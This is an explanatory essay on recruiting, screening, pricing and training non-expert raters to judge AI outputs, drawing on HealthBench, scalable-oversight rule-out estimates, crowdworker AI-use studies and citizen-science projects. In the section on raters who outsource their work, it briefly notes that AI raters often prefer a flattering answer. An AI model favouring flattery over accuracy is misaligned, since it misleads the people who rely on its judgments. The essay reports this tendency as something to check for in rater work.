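The pharmacist can write one checklist item: "The answer warns that taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding." Anyone who can read can then check whether an answer includes the warning. The pharmacist still has to supply the knowledge, but only once, however many chatbots answer the man's question.

OpenAI used this approach in HealthBench, its 2025 test of health chatbots. It worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, and each of the 5,000 conversations has its own physician-written rubric, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, each worth up to 10 points or carrying a penalty, TechRound reports. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied the rubrics to Google's AI-written search summaries, using a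 median of 12 criteria per summary. About 70% of these criteria described something the summary should contain, and the rest described something it should avoid.

The grader, OpenAI's model GPT-4.1, judges one criterion at a time, and the final score is the points earned divided by the points available. Suppose the rubric for the ibuprofen question gives 10 points for the bleeding warning, 5 for suggesting a safer painkiller and 5 for the correct maximum dose, and deducts 8 for telling the man to stop his warfarin. An answer that gives only the dose earns 5 of 20 points, or 0.25. The grader doesn't need an explanation of why the warning matters to give this polite, accurate but dangerous answer a low score.

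Physicians who answered the HealthBench conversations without AI did worse than the most advanced models, according to National Law Review's *HealthBench*. So physicians could say what a good answer should contain more reliably than they could write one. Length may explain some of the gap, since a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion.

OpenAI tested the grader by comparing its verdicts with 60,896 grades from physicians, using macro F1. F1 for the verdict "met" combines the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that the physicians agreed with and the share of the physicians' "met" verdicts that the grader matched. Macro F1 averages this with the same figure for "not met". The physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would score only about 0.44.

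Overall, AI graders seem to match physicians about as well as physicians match each other. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, report that GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* reports 0.707 from repeating the check on a sample. In *MeditronFO* (2026), physicians scored 0.672 against one another on the same measure, and another model, Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.698 against them. The result was less favourable in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), where AI graders scored between 0.667 and 0.674 against physicians whose agreement with one another was 0.728, but that check covered only 52 cases.

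This is a modest standard, though, because two physicians who graded the same case disagreed about 22% of the time. With 77% of criteria met, chance would produce agreement about 65% of the time, so their kappa was a little under 0.4. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in grades and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. Nearly all the rest depended on the particular case. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Writing clearer test cases would therefore reduce disagreement, but only a little, because these gaps explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

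They also found no sign that it mattered whether physicians graded within their own specialty. If that is right, the company has less need to match specialists to subfields when it uses a rubric. But they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases the physician had graded, and this method could easily have missed a real effect.

The grader check has a larger gap because it used only 34 criteria, all shared by many conversations. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, 85% of the criteria each applied to only one conversation, like the line about warfarin. *MeditronFO* found that its own grader was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on such specific criteria, so two graders that look equally good on the shared criteria can still give different scores on the rest.

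HealthBench compared physicians with a model, not with lay raters. *ClinConsensus* (2026) comes a little closer by comparing two groups of physicians, one of 90, mostly residents, and one of 45, mostly senior. Both groups applied the same rubrics to answers from Chinese medical models, and their agreement was "substantial but non-uniform". But residents are doctors, so the study did not test lay raters either. Lay raters would probably do well on a criterion such as "mentions the risk of bleeding" and worse on "explains the risk accurately", which requires them to rely on their own knowledge. Rubric writers who want lay raters to apply their criteria should therefore split those of the second type into statements that a reader can check for in the answer.

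A checklist also misses faults that its writer did not foresee. If a chatbot told the man to crush his tablets and inject them, the ibuprofen rubric above would deduct no points. A specialist therefore needs to read some outputs without the rubric and add any faults it missed to the list.

OpenAI has since released HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' own questions. Its 525 tasks were selected from 15,079 conversations and cover 26 specialties, according to *MDIA* (2026). Each task again has its own physician-written rubric, and the score now corrects for length, as *InclusionMed* (2026) explains. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.4 model beat physicians who had unlimited time and web access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

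### The claim that crowds fail on specialist subjects

Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, argue that crowdsourced ratings work for simple images and sentiment but fail where a task requires domain knowledge. Their organisation, Forum AI, builds automated judges from experts' standards, so it has an interest in the answer. They cite the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded in 2009 that expert intuition is reliable when a field has regular patterns and the expert has practised for a long time with feedback. This is a good reason to trust some specialists on some questions, but it doesn't show how badly a non-specialist would do, particularly one with written instructions.

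The experiments concern how chatbots report the news. Senior experts explained how they judge sources and political neutrality, and the team turned the interviews into written standards. Two experts who had not helped write the standards then used them to sort the sources that chatbots cited into six types, such as scholarly or commercial, and to flag outlets under state control. On a held-out test set, their agreement was 0.83 for the types and 0.69 for the flags, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. An automated judge that followed the standards matched the experts' consensus with an F1 of 0.81 on types and 0.97 on flags.

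Goldfarb and colleagues compared their expert-guided judge with two that AI coding agents had built from a short description of the task, without the experts' standards. They did not test a crowd. The expert-guided judge agreed with the experts on which sources were bad with a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.03 and 0.30 for the other two. But "bad" meant commercial, informal, state-controlled or outside the source's competence. The unguided judges never received that definition and scored sources on 1–5 scales of their own, so some of the gap shows only that they could not guess the definition. When ranking whole responses by source quality, even the guided judge had a correlation of just 0.37 with the experts.

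The study is better evidence for writing standards down than for excluding non-experts. Experts who had not helped write the standards could apply them, and so could a model. To test the claim about crowds, Forum AI could give the same standards to motivated newspaper readers and have them label the same 150 or so sources. They might do quite well, since anyone can look up facts such as who owns a broadcaster.

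### When a specialist can only rule an answer out

Some questions cross so many fields that no specialist can answer them, and nobody can write a reliable rubric. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure a model's accuracy from answers that only rule something out. For example, a cardiologist who cannot name a patient's disease may still be sure that it isn't a heart disease.

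For example, the company could test the model on 400 diagnostic questions, each with four options from four different specialties. For each question, it picks one of the four specialists at random and asks only whether the option from their field is correct. On average, the specialists will confirm their option on 100 questions and rule it out on 300. For those 300, the company counts how often the model chose the ruled-out option. A wrong answer has a one-in-three chance of being that option, so the count includes about a third of the model's mistakes. If the model chose the ruled-out option 30 times, or 10% of the time, its real error rate is about 30%.

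In general, with K options, the estimate of accuracy is

Â = (K − 1)q − (K − 2),

where q is the share of questions on which the model avoided the ruled-out option. Here that gives 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.70.

A rule-out contains less information than a full answer. The standard error in the example is 5.2 percentage points, against 2.6 if the company had known the right answer to the same 300 questions. To match n full answers, the company needs n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) rule-outs, where K is the number of options and A is the model's true accuracy. That is about 3.9 rule-outs for each full answer here. The company also has the 100 confirmed answers, and combining both sets brings the standard error down to about 3.4 points. With full answers to all 400 questions, it would be 2.3. The number of rule-outs needed rises steeply with the number of options. If there are 16 options and the model is right 20%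 of the time, it takes 71 rule-outs to match one full answer.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on existing benchmarks, using the known answers to simulate the specialists' replies. On questions from a US medical licensing exam, the estimate was 92.7% from rule-outs and 92.9% from the same number of full answers. A search procedure that used the method as a training signal also designed AI agents that beat hand-designed ones on three tests. But the simulated specialists made no mistakes. Real specialists do, and the formula magnifies the effect of their mistakes on the estimate. If 2% of the rule-outs in the example had wrongly excluded the correct option, the estimate would fall from 70% to about 66%.

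Non-experts can also rule out answers, for instance when an answer breaks a requirement in the question. The company can reject an answer on that basis, but it should not put the non-expert's verdict into the formula, which assumes that every wrong option is equally likely to be ruled out. Non-experts would mostly exclude the obviously wrong options, which a good model also avoids, so the estimate would be too high. The method also needs a fixed set of options, and few chatbot conversations have one. Some open-ended problems can be recast as a choice among fixed options, as when engineers looking for a fault each confirm that it is not in their own component.

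### What each arrangement costs

As an illustration, if non-experts earn $20 an hour, specialists earn $100, and both judge ten items an hour, a judgment costs $2 from a non-expert and $10 from a specialist. The company can then have five non-experts judge an item for the price of one specialist. Whenever both groups work at the same speed, this number equals the specialist's wage divided by the non-expert's.

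That ratio is often lower than five. At $50 an hour, the median in the adverts, a specialist costs $5 an item, and the company can afford only two non-experts for the same money. *ResearchQA* (2025) paid its expert annotators, nearly all of them PhD students, $25 an hour, and at that rate the money for one specialist would cover only one non-expert. The ratio also falls when non-experts work slowly. A non-expert who has to look things up and judges only four items an hour costs $5 an item, so five of them cost $25 an item.

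Dividing the work usually saves more than replacing one group with the other. Suppose 300 of 1,000 outputs require background knowledge to judge. Having the $100 specialist rate everything costs $10,000. If one non-expert checks all 1,000 for everyday faults and the specialist reads only the 300, the total is $5,000. The saving depends on finding the right 300, and non-experts can't do that reliably because they would overlook answers like the one about ibuprofen. A broad rule, such as sending every question that names a medicine to a pharmacist, is safer. For another $350, the specialist could also read a random 35 of the remaining 700 to check for outputs the rule missed.

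Rubrics save money when many answers share a prompt. A rubric that takes the specialist an hour to write costs $100, but it lets a non-expert grade each answer for $2 instead of the specialist's $10. The company recovers the cost with the thirteenth answer. A developer that puts the same question to every new version of its model will reach thirteen answers quickly, but for a conversation that only one user will have, it is cheaper to let the specialist read the answer.

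## Recruiting and screening raters

These savings depend on finding non-experts who can do the checks the company assigns. Application forms can help the company decide where to look, but applicants with similar forms can score very differently on a test, so it should hire mainly on test scores.

### Experience with AI-written text

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) studied who can tell AI-written articles from human-written ones. Recognising AI text differs from judging its quality, but both require close reading of a model's output, and in this study the correct answer was known for every article.

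Their first five raters, all freelancers, judged 60 articles each. Half came from American publications such as the New York Times, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the other half under matching titles. Four raters either never used language models or didn't use them for writing. On average, they caught 57% of the AI articles but also mistook 52% of the human ones for AI, which is close to guessing. One of these four was a writer with a doctorate or professional degree. The fifth rater, who edited AI-written text every day, made almost no mistakes.

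The researchers then recruited another ten frequent users with backgrounds in writing or editing. The recruits first judged five articles that most of the first group had misjudged, and only five of the ten got at least four right. Those five went on to the rest of the 60 articles, and four of them reached the pass mark of 54. These four and the original editor formed a panel of five "experts", who received no training or feedback. The panel's majority vote was wrong on one of 240 new articles. Some of the new articles came from other models, including one that was given a list of the raters' clues and told to avoid them.

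All ten recruits were frequent users of ChatGPT, the experience the paper's title credits, but only four passed. Some of the others might have passed the longer test if the researchers had let them take it. Frequent use was a good criterion for finding candidates, but the researchers still needed the test to choose among them. Asking applicants to rate their own ability would have helped little, since the four weak raters' confidence averaged 4.0 out of 5 and the experts' averaged 4.4.

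A 60-item test did not fully predict how well raters would do on a newer model. One member of the panel caught at least 87% of the articles by GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 17% of those by o1-Pro, a newer OpenAI model, and none of the disguised ones. This rater took slang and contractions as signs of a human author, and o1-Pro used both. A company should therefore test its raters again when it changes the model.

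Nobody seems to have repeated the study directly. The nearest evidence is about people with credentials who were not selected for practice with AI text, and they mostly do badly. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review, lists a test in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human-written ones. In another, 45 licensed mental-health clinicians could not tell a model's advice from an expert's. These results fit those of Russell and colleagues but don't show that frequent users would have done better on the same texts.

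### Expertise that raters claim

Many platforms let a company filter raters by the skills they say they have. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) is a rare test of such a filter. In the study, 73 people each read 48 Reddit comments and judged whether the word "they" referred to a group, a person in general ("any expert worth their salt") or one specific person.

Forty-one of the raters were Prolific crowdworkers who had listed "English language" among their skills. They were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for 25 crowdworkers who hadn't listed it. Seven local students, whom Hartmann had picked for their good results in linguistics classes, scored 80.8%.

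The study is good evidence against relying on Prolific's "English language" category to find experts, but it is little evidence about whether knowing linguistics helps. Hartmann cautions that the category probably did not convey to participants that it meant linguistics, so many of the self-described experts may simply have been confident speakers of English. The students' lead is also uncertain, because there were only seven of them and it could be due to chance (p = 0.104). Two had taken a course on gender and sexuality in English, which may have helped with this particular pronoun. Still, all seven spoke English as a second language, so requiring native speakers would have excluded the group with the highest average.

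Recruiting only students would also have excluded good raters. A student had the highest human score, 95.7%, but one crowdworker scored 89.6%, well above the students' average.

The study also shows the danger of very short tests. A few of the 48 comments made sense only to someone who opened the original Reddit thread, and Hartmann used these to catch inattentive raters. Each person usually saw four of them. From the students and the self-described experts, Hartmann dropped everyone who did worse than chance on these comments, then kept the more accurate half of the rest. The remaining 20 people averaged 78.5%. Only two were students, although the students as a group had averaged 80.8%, so the attention check had probably removed several good raters. With only four items, a rater who would get 70% right in the long run gets at most one right about 8% of the time.

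### Volunteers and paid crowdworkers

Crowdworkers usually earn a fixed amount per item, so they earn more by hurrying. Volunteers don't have that incentive, and they choose work that interests them. In *Lessons Learned from a Citizen Science Project for Natural Language Processing*, Klie, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested whether volunteers are a practical alternative by asking them to redo part of a dataset that crowdworkers had already labelled. Each item paired a claim with an opinion, and the volunteers marked whether the opinion supported the claim, opposed it or did neither.

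Volunteers recruited through mailing lists and university courses produced high-quality labels, judging by how closely the labels matched the crowdworkers' final answers. Because those answers were the standard, the comparison could show that volunteers were about as good as crowdworkers but not that they were better.

Getting enough labels was harder. In two months, 98 volunteers labelled 906 items, about 8% of the dataset. They averaged 15 labels each, though most contributed far fewer, and activity on many channels dropped soon after each call for volunteers. Even at a steady pace, labelling the whole dataset would have taken more than two years. Mailing lists brought in 55 people, compared with 15 from Twitter, LinkedIn and Facebook together. The lists were for people interested in language research and machine learning, so many of these volunteers were probably closer to specialists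 than to the general public.

Two later projects recruited far more volunteers to build training data for chatbots. In OpenAssistant (2023), over 13,500 people wrote prompts, wrote replies as the assistant, and ranked and graded each other's replies. They produced about 161,000 messages in 35 languages and 461,000 quality ratings. Aya (2024), led by the research arm of the AI company Cohere, had about 3,000 contributors in 119 countries. They wrote or corrected about 204,000 pairs of prompts and answers in 65 languages, many of which other datasets had neglected. For much of that work, the main qualification was fluency, which no professional body certifies. The two projects show that volunteers can produce training data in bulk, but they are weaker evidence about accuracy because neither was designed to compare its volunteers with specialists.

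### Whose views are missing

Volunteers select themselves, and the result can be lopsided. Among OpenAssistant contributors who answered a survey, 89% were men and the median age was 26. Most of the messages were in English or Spanish.

Leaving some people out may matter little for questions of fact, but on questions of taste or offence their opinions are part of the right answer. Recruiting more volunteers through the same channels would not fix this. Paying raters might help somewhat, since some people cannot afford to work for nothing. The organiser can also set quotas by age, sex or language.

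Zent, Khadar and colleagues (2026), in *Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment*, propose working with existing communities that have a shared identity, norms and lasting goals, such as the players of Foldit, a computer game about protein folding. Crowdworkers, who mostly work alone on short jobs, would not qualify, nor would ChatGPT's users as a whole. Members of a community know what they would use an AI system for. They can discuss a disputed output where they normally settle disputes, and revise their criteria as they see more outputs. Wikipedia editors have curated data, built models and audited the outputs of classifiers that grade the quality of edits.

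This idea is attractive for questions on which a community's own opinion counts, and Wikipedia's editors are among the most engaged non-experts. But Zent and colleagues argue for it without running an experiment, so we don't know how accurate such feedback would be. They also acknowledge that the people who take part in such projects often don't represent everyone the system affects. A developer also needs the community's consent. Zent and colleagues cite the use of language models on the Reddit forum r/changemyview, which they say harmed members because nobody had put their interests first.

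### How long a test must be

Suppose a company sets a pass mark of 85% on yes-or-no items, and an applicant is right 70% of the time. On a 20-item test the applicant needs 17 correct answers, and the chance of getting them is

Σ (from k = 17 to 20) C(20, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(20−k) ≈ 0.107,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 20 items the applicant gets right. So about 11% of such applicants pass by luck. On a 60-item test with the same pass mark they need 51, and only 0.6% get there.

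| Applicant's true accuracy | Passes with 17 of 20 | Passes with 51 of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 11% | 0.6% |
| 85% | 65% | 59% |
| 90% | 87% | 93% |

Good raters, who are right 90% of the time, also fail the longer test about half as often as the shorter one. The longer test makes little difference for applicants whose accuracy is right at the pass mark, since they have a roughly even chance of passing at either length.

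How much the extra items help depends on who applies. If 80 of 100 applicants are weak raters who are right 70% of the time and 20 are strong raters who are right 90% of the time, about 9 weak and 17 strong raters will pass the short test, so about a third of the company's hires will be weak. With the long test, the company can expect 18 or 19 strong raters and usually no weak ones.

At $2 a judgment, the non-expert price used earlier, testing all 100 applicants costs $4,000 with the short test and $12,000 with the long one. For about $6,100, the company could instead give everyone the short test and then give the 26 or so who pass another 40 items, with a pass mark of 34. Almost no weak raters pass both stages, but the company ends up with about three fewer strong ones than with the 60-item test. Russell and colleagues economised similarly by starting their recruits on five hard articles.

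All this assumes that people take the test once. Someone who is right 70% of the time and tries three different 20-item tests has a 29% chance of passing at least one, so the company should limit retakes and watch for people with several accounts. It should also spread a long test over several sittings. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), where readers tried to recognise AI-written news, accuracy declined after about 30 items. Russell and colleagues gave their raters a week for each set of 60 articles and let them save their work.

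A long screening test with a bad answer key will consistently reject good applicants. Hartmann's instructions classed "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but they also described statements that apply to all members of a group as generic. Many raters followed the general description and were marked wrong, and Hartmann has since decided to revise the categories. If a company asks applicants to explain some of their answers, it may find such mistakes in the key before it rejects good raters.

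People also try harder on an entrance test than they do in routine work. The organiser should therefore continue to mix test items into the paid tasks and keep or drop raters based on their record, much as forecasting tournaments identify their best volunteers by past scores.

### Asking the same question twice

Writing test items is expensive, and matters of taste may have no correct answer. Repeating questions avoids both problems, because the organiser only needs to show a rater the same item some days apart and compare the answers.

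A rater who answers the same yes-or-no question of fact differently the second time must have been wrong once. Someone who does this on 20% of repeated questions is therefore wrong in at least 10% of their answers to repeated questions. But consistent raters aren't necessarily accurate. A rater who doesn't know that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin will consistently approve answers that omit the warning.

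Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, checked two existing datasets for contradictions by comparing the scores, on a 100-point scale, that the same person had given to identical or very similar items. The scores differed by 15 points or more in 20% of pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to much the same request in different words.

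Some of the contradictions reflect the item more than the rater. In PRISM, one rater scored a chatbot's "Hi there! How can I help you today?" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a rater gave clearly different scores to an identical exchange, and judged that in 57% of them there was nothing to hold a real opinion about. In such cases the organiser should drop the item, because replacing the rater would not help.

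The researchers also tested whether a rater's demographics, politics, psychology or behaviour predicted inconsistency. These explained very little of it, so a company can't use an application form to screen for consistency.

It is less clear whether inconsistent raters should be dismissed. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, and removing the inconsistent ones changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that unstable judgments make the data too lenient. Another possible explanation is that someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. A consistency filter would then favour strict raters over careful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering leads to a better reward model. Until that is known, it seems safer to review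 the work of raters who contradict themselves than to dismiss them automatically.

Repeating questions also fails to reveal differences in how raters understand the instructions. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each can answer consistently and still disagree with the other. To find such differences, the organiser has to ask raters what they think the word means.

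### Raters who pass the work to an AI

An applicant can now pass many tests by asking a chatbot. Hartmann also gave the pronoun task to AI models, and the best one, Kimi K3, was right 94.5% of the time. A crowdworker who had pasted every comment into it would have ranked second among the humans in the study. A company that hires such a person pays human wages for a model's ratings, and may then use those ratings to check a similar model.

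How often raters use AI to write their answers depends heavily on where they are recruited. For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey about drones on two platforms in July and August 2025. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific of using AI for their written answers, and 83.7% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. All participants had approval ratings above 98% on their platform, so the ratings did not screen out the suspected AI users. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some were working together or were the same person.

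Xu and Malkin recorded keystrokes and flagged anyone who copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted something for every open question, or admitted using AI. They could not confirm who had actually used it. None of their Prolific participants admitted using AI, but Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* that 34% of Prolific participants in an earlier study did. Because these figures differ so much, an organiser should measure AI use in its own project.

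Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI-written ones. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, so some of the less experienced researchers had probably missed them. Researchers relied most on two signs, an AI-like style and unusually fast work. But speed may be a poor clue, because the people Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took longer than the rest, with a median of about ten minutes against six. That difference could be due to chance.

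Some simple questions were more revealing. When Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist or technologist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with only one of the other participants. When asked for the shape of a red ball, the suspected users mostly wrote "sphere" or "spherical", while most others wrote "round" or "circle". These questions will stop working as models change and people learn about them.

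Attempts to stop participants from using AI had mixed results. On Prolific, the number of suspected users fell from four in 50 to none when the survey included a request not to use AI, but with so few cases this could be chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk backfired. Some participants seem to have disabled the tracking, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy.

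All these figures come from surveys with written answers. Someone who only has to click on the better of two outputs saves less effort by asking a chatbot, but also leaves almost no evidence of it. A company can ask for a short written reason with some ratings, so that it has text to examine. It can also supervise the entrance test and include test items that popular models are known to get wrong. For example, AI raters often prefer a flattering answer when people are evenly split, so a rater who chooses the flattering answer nearly every time is worth checking.

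### What EU law requires of overseers

In the European Union, people who oversee high-risk AI systems in use, such as a recruiter who reviews a program's ranking of job applicants, will soon have to meet a legal standard. The standard does not cover raters who only produce training data. The text in the European Commission's *Article 26* requires an organisation that uses such a system to assign its oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need.

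The European Commission's *Article 14* places a matching duty on the companies that supply these systems. They must design and deliver each system so that its overseers can understand its capabilities and limits, notice problems, interpret its output, guard against over-relying on it, overrule it and stop it. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

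These rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, which include hiring, education and credit scoring. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The EU postponed both dates in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), partly because the technical standards that companies would follow were not ready.

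Neither article defines competence or requires a professional qualification. Under these articles, a bank could appoint an engaged non-expert to oversee its credit-scoring system, though other laws may reserve some decisions for licensed professionals. If a regulator asked for evidence of this person's competence, a record of scores on realistic test items would probably be better than a CV.

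## Training raters

Screening finds people who can already do part of the job, and training can teach them some of the rest. They can learn the project's categories, such as the difference between a wrong dose and a missing warning. They can also learn to judge how sure to be and develop the habit of checking. Training can seldom give them a professional's background, because raters train for hours or weeks, while a pharmacist trains for years.

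Raters can sometimes make up for a lack of medical knowledge by routinely checking facts. If a company trains them to look up every pair of medicines mentioned in a conversation, they will learn that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin even if they didn't already know. But a man asking about ibuprofen for a sore knee might not name warfarin, and say only that a nurse tests his blood every few weeks. A pharmacist may guess that he takes warfarin, but the trained rater has no second drug to look up.

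### Training in stages

Gravity Spy, an online project, trains its volunteers while they work. It supports LIGO, two American detectors that measure gravitational waves, which are ripples in space from events such as black hole mergers. Short bursts of noise, called glitches, can hide these signals or look like them. Volunteers sort images of glitches into classes with names like "blip" and "whistle". More than 32,000 registered users, and many unregistered ones, have made over 7.4 million classifications (Zevin, Jackson and colleagues, 2023, *Gravity Spy*).

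A newcomer starts with a tutorial of about 400 words, typical images of each class, and a field guide with more examples. The newcomer then sorts real images into blips, whistles and "none of the above". Some of these images are test items that scientists have already classified, and the volunteer sees the scientists' answer immediately after classifying each one. People who agree with the scientists often enough move up to a level with six options, then to ten and finally to twenty. The images also get harder. The first level contains only those that image-recognition software labels with roughly 90% confidence or more, and later levels include images it labels with less confidence.

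A company could train its medicine raters in much the same way. Beginners would use the packet leaflet to check whether the dose in an answer is right, wrong or missing. Later they would look for missing warnings, and then for faults buried in long, confident answers. Raters would also need a refresher whenever the company changed the instructions or the model, because old clues stop working, as they did for the reader who could spot GPT-4o's articles but few of o1-Pro's. Practice may help even without lessons, since raters' unaided accuracy rose between waves in one fact-checking experiment.

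*Teaching Citizen Scientists to Categorize Glitches using Machine Learning Guided Training* (Jackson, Østerlund and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the stages help by randomly assigning new volunteers either to the stages or to all twenty options at once. The staged group agreed with the scientists on 90% of test items and the other group on 54%, though elsewhere the paper gives 95% and 60%. Much of that gap must come from the number of options, since random guessing is right a third of the time with three options and 5% of the time with twenty.

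When both groups faced all twenty options, the staged group scored 56% and the other group 46%. This comparison is still biased towards the staged group, because it includes only the 15 members who had already earned three promotions, whereas the 45 people in the other group had not had to earn any. Some or all of the 10-point difference could be due to weaker volunteers dropping out along the way.

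There is better evidence that stages keep people interested. In the staged group, 90% of the recorded volunteers classified at least one image, compared with 71% of the others, and those who did averaged 228 classifications, compared with 121. But only 30 of the 222 people who began at the first level ever worked at the highest. This is acceptable for Gravity Spy because it also needs people to classify the easy images. A company that needs every rater to do the full task would have to pay them to finish the training.

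Zevin and colleagues report that feedback from scientists helped volunteers most at the early levels. On harder images, volunteers relied more on what others had written on the discussion boards. Contract raters who work alone and aren't allowed to discuss a project don't have that help.

### Where trained birdwatchers fall short

*Evaluating Data Quality and Changes in Species Identification* (Farr, Ngo and Olsen, 2023) used three years of bird surveys from Salt Lake City to compare trained volunteers with professionals, whereas Gravity Spy's experiment compared volunteers with other volunteers. The city's Tracy Aviary trains 30 to 40 volunteers each year. They take nine weeks of online lessons with quizzes and attend at least four outdoor practice sessions. The organisers found that people learned best when lessons grouped similar species together and covered migratory birds only once the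 birds had arrived.

At the end of training, volunteers who identify at least 80% of the species in a test and pass a practical assessment can work as observers. The rest can work as recorders, who write down what an observer reports. This arrangement makes sense for raters too, because people who narrowly fail can keep learning beside someone who passed.

The 49 volunteers in the analysis recognised 42.6% of bird songs and calls before training and 72.7% afterwards. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so some of the gain may come from practice that keen birdwatchers would have had anyway. The average volunteer was still below the 80% mark after training, at least on sounds.

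Farr and colleagues then matched 283 surveys by 15 volunteer observers with 283 by three professional biologists at the same places and at similar times of the season. The two groups' estimates of how far away the birds were were almost the same. Volunteers counted 28.0 birds per survey and professionals 24.5. The paper treats these counts as equivalent because the difference (p = 0.02) did not meet its strict threshold for significance (p < 0.01), but a 14% difference is not obviously negligible.

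The clearest gap was in the number of species identified. Professionals averaged 11.4 per survey, about 1.5 more than the volunteers. The volunteers mostly fell behind on birds that are hard to tell apart. Professionals recorded five times as many Wilson's warblers and found three species that no volunteer recorded. Ecologists use many of these difficult birds to judge the health of riverside habitat, so the small average gap understates the difference in some of the most useful data.

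Farr and colleagues think the volunteers noticed these birds but could not name them. Volunteers entered "unknown bird" 366 times and professionals 130 times. The extra 236 entries amount to 0.83 per survey, so even if each were a different missing species, they would explain only a little over half of the gap. Volunteers probably overlooked the other species or mistook them for more common ones. But the professionals' answers served as the standard, and they may sometimes have named birds that weren't there. The difference matters to a company because it can send every "unknown" to a specialist but can't pick out confident mistakes, which look like any other answer.

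The aviary can correct for the gap statistically by estimating how likely each group is to detect each species. It can do this only because professionals surveyed the same places. To make the same correction, a company would need specialists to rate some of the items its non-experts rated.

### The Good Judgment Project

Knowing when to answer "unknown" depends partly on knowing how sure to be. The best-known attempt to teach this skill is the Good Judgment Project, whose volunteers forecast world events in a tournament run by the US intelligence agencies' research arm. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the project gathered thousands of people online and won the tournament, which lasted from 2011 to 2015.

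*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years of the tournament, in which participants gave probabilities for 199 outcomes, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by the end of 2011. The organisers recruited through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs, and required a bachelor's degree and about two hours of psychological and political tests. Almost two thirds of the recruits had some postgraduate training, and 83% were men. Participants received $150 for the first year and $250 for the second, regardless of accuracy. Most were engaged non-experts, since they didn't need a qualification in politics, but they were far from representative of the public.

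The project measured accuracy with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is

B = (f − o)² + ((1 − f) − (1 − o))²,

where f is the forecast probability of "yes" and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. Someone who says 70% scores 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 if the event happens and 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98 if it doesn't. Saying 50% always scores 0.5.

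The score rewards people for reporting their true confidence. A person who believes in a 70% chance, and says so, expects an average score of 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42. If they exaggerate to 90%, the expected score worsens to 0.50. A company can score its raters this way by asking how sure they are of each verdict on a test item.

In the first year, the organisers randomly assigned 1,593 forecasters to one of nine arrangements. Three included no training, three included training in imagining different scenarios, and three included training in probability. Both courses took about 45 minutes, and people could return to the material all year. The probability course taught forecasters to start from how often similar events had happened before, to average several estimates, and to beware of overconfidence. Some people worked alone, some worked alone but saw the spread of other people's forecasts,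 and some discussed the questions in teams of up to 25. The organisers kept the most effective arrangements for the second year.

The table gives average Brier scores for forecasts from the middle two weeks of each question. Lower is better.

| Forecasters | No training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, year 1 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts, year 1 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
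| In teams, year 1 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Alone, year 2 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| In teams, year 2 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

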